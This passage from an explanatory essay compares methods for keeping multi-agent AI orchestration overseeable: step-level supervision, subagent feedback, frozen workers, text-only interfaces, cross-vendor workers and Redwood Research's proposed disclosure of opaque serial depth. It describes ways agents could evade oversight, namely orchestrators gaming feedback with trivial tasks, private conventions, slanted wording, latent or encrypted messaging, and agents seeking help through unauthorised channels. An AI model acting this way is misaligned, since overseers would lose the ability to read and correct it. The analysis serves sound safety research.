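| Further training | GAIA success | GAIA2 success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Final results only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Subagent feedback only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Training on feedback about individual decisions worked about as well as training on final results, and removing final results from the combination of the two lowered performance by only two to three points. That suggests supervising steps needn't reduce performance much. But the judge sees how each assignment turned out, so its feedback can still depend on outcomes even without an outcome reward, and it isn't approval in MONA's sense.

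The same experiments also tested an existing method that is closer to MONA than training on final results is. In this method, a language model scores candidate decisions against a rubric. It scored three points higher than training on final results on GAIA and two points lower on GAIA2. The two training methods may differ in other ways, so these results only roughly indicate how supervising the steps affects performance.

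People don't judge the steps here either, although they could read the hints, which are in ordinary language. An orchestrator could avoid negative feedback from its subagents by giving them trivial tasks, or more tools and time than they need. Feng and colleagues collected their runs once and trained on that fixed set, which gave the orchestrator little opportunity to learn such tricks. Repeating the collection and training many times would give it more.

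The requests can expand a subagent's abilities in the middle of a task, but they also give a stuck subagent an official way to ask for help, with a record of what it asked for and why. In one task, a subagent needed a population figure from an old version of a Wikipedia page. After 26 unsuccessful or incomplete steps, it asked for access to past versions, and the orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and a budget of 15 steps. In the July attack, by contrast, agents with impossible tasks looked for help through channels that nobody had authorised. A subagent in the drug review that can't find an appendix should be able to ask for it or stop, and the developer should limit what the orchestrator may grant.

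### Frozen workers, plain text and different makers

Developers usually freeze subagents for practical reasons, but freezing them also affects safety, and the loan experiment gives some direct evidence of how. With ordinary training, the model first learned tricks that needed little cooperation from the decision maker, then better ones that required both steps to adapt to each other. Freezing the decision maker prevents that second stage, but a frozen decision maker can still respond to slanted wording it already understands.

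Using workers from different makers also pushes the orchestrator to write clearly. Liu and colleagues trained their orchestrator with small Qwen models as workers, then replaced them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the orchestrator still beat every competitor. It would probably have done worse if it had relied on private conventions with the Qwen models, so swapping the workers is an easy way to test for such conventions. The test wouldn't reliably catch slanted wording, because another maker's model might react to tone in the same way.

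Using models from different companies also makes latent communication harder, since methods such as LatentMAS require both agents to use the same model. Feng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash direct DeepSeek workers, with all communication in text. Zhang notes that Moonshot has previewed a feature for coordinating agents from several companies. But a developer that uses another company's model gives up some control, because it can't inspect or retrain that model.

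A fixed text format can be useful even when all the agents run the same model. When Feng and colleagues removed any one of the three parts of the subagents' requests, the success rate fell, and removing the evidence lowered it most. This is a modest sign of faithfulness, because removing the evidence would have made no difference if the orchestrator had been ignoring it. Even with these messages, the system cost less per task on both GAIA and GAIA2 than the two frameworks it was compared with, because its subagents wasted less work.

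### What companies would disclose

Outsiders can't rely on a text interface if they don't know whether a company still uses one. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies regularly report how much reasoning and communication their systems can do outside readable text.

Its main measure is opaque serial depth, which comes from Google DeepMind. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each counting as one unit of depth. If the model turns its computation into a word after every pass through the layers, its opaque serial depth is about 100, however long it reasons in writing. If it can feed its internal state back through the layers ten times before it writes anything, the depth is about 1,000. If three such models work in sequence and pass on internal states instead of text, their combined depth is about 3,000.

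Because sharing parts of a KV cache adds little depth, Redwood Research wants companies to report more than this number:

- The approximate range of opaque serial depth across their models, ideally as a multiple of the depth of a public model.
- Whether agents communicate through internal states, keep shared memories in that form, or receive parts of each other's KV caches.
- Evidence on how hard their models are to monitor, and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests.
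- A policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, with a rough indication of how much they invest in less readable designs.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. To protect trade secrets, outside evaluators could verify the depth figures by interviewing employees. Employees would also have a way to report false statements.

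This would show outsiders whether agents still exchange text, but not whether customers can read it. Encrypting an English message adds no opaque serial depth, so a system like OpenAI's multi-agent mode could score well while hiding every assignment from developers. Redwood Research also describes how to test a single model's reasoning and actions in much more detail than how to test messages between agents, which would contain an orchestrator's instructions.

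### Methods and benefits compared

In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the benefit or something close to it, and "argued" means the case for the benefit rests on reasoning. A dash means the method doesn't address the benefit.

| Method | Readable record | Bounded parts | Safe parts make a safe whole | No agent pursues an overall goal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA, Farquhar and colleagues | Measured in one task: summaries stopped hiding nationality | – | Measured in three small environments: no multi-step cheating | Argued: no step earns a reward for later results | Many approvals, and the loss of good strategies that overseers don't understand |
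| Completeness check, Liu and colleagues | Measured only for valid format, not for whether people can follow the plan | – | – | – | Very little |
| OrchRM, Tsang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Saves computing |
| Subagent feedback, Feng and colleagues | Argued: requests include reasons and evidence | Argued both ways: subagents can ask for help officially, but their limits can grow | Argued: local problems reach the orchestrator | – | Extra messages, though the total cost fell |
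| Frozen subagents | Measured in one task: prevents tricks that need both sides to adapt, but not slanted wording | Argued: training can't weaken a subagent's restraint | – | Argued: only the orchestrator learns from the final reward | Subagents don't improve |
| Fixed text interface | Argued: every message passes through text; measured in part, since removing the evidence hurt results | – | – | – | Can be slower and less accurate than latent communication |
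| Workers from different makers | Argued: instructions must make sense to unfamiliar models; one successful swap supports this | – | Measured: leading models' errors still overlap heavily | Argued: workers have separate training | Less control over the workers |
| Disclosure, Redwood Research | Argued: outsiders learn whether agents still use text | – | – | – | Some loss of commercial secrecy |
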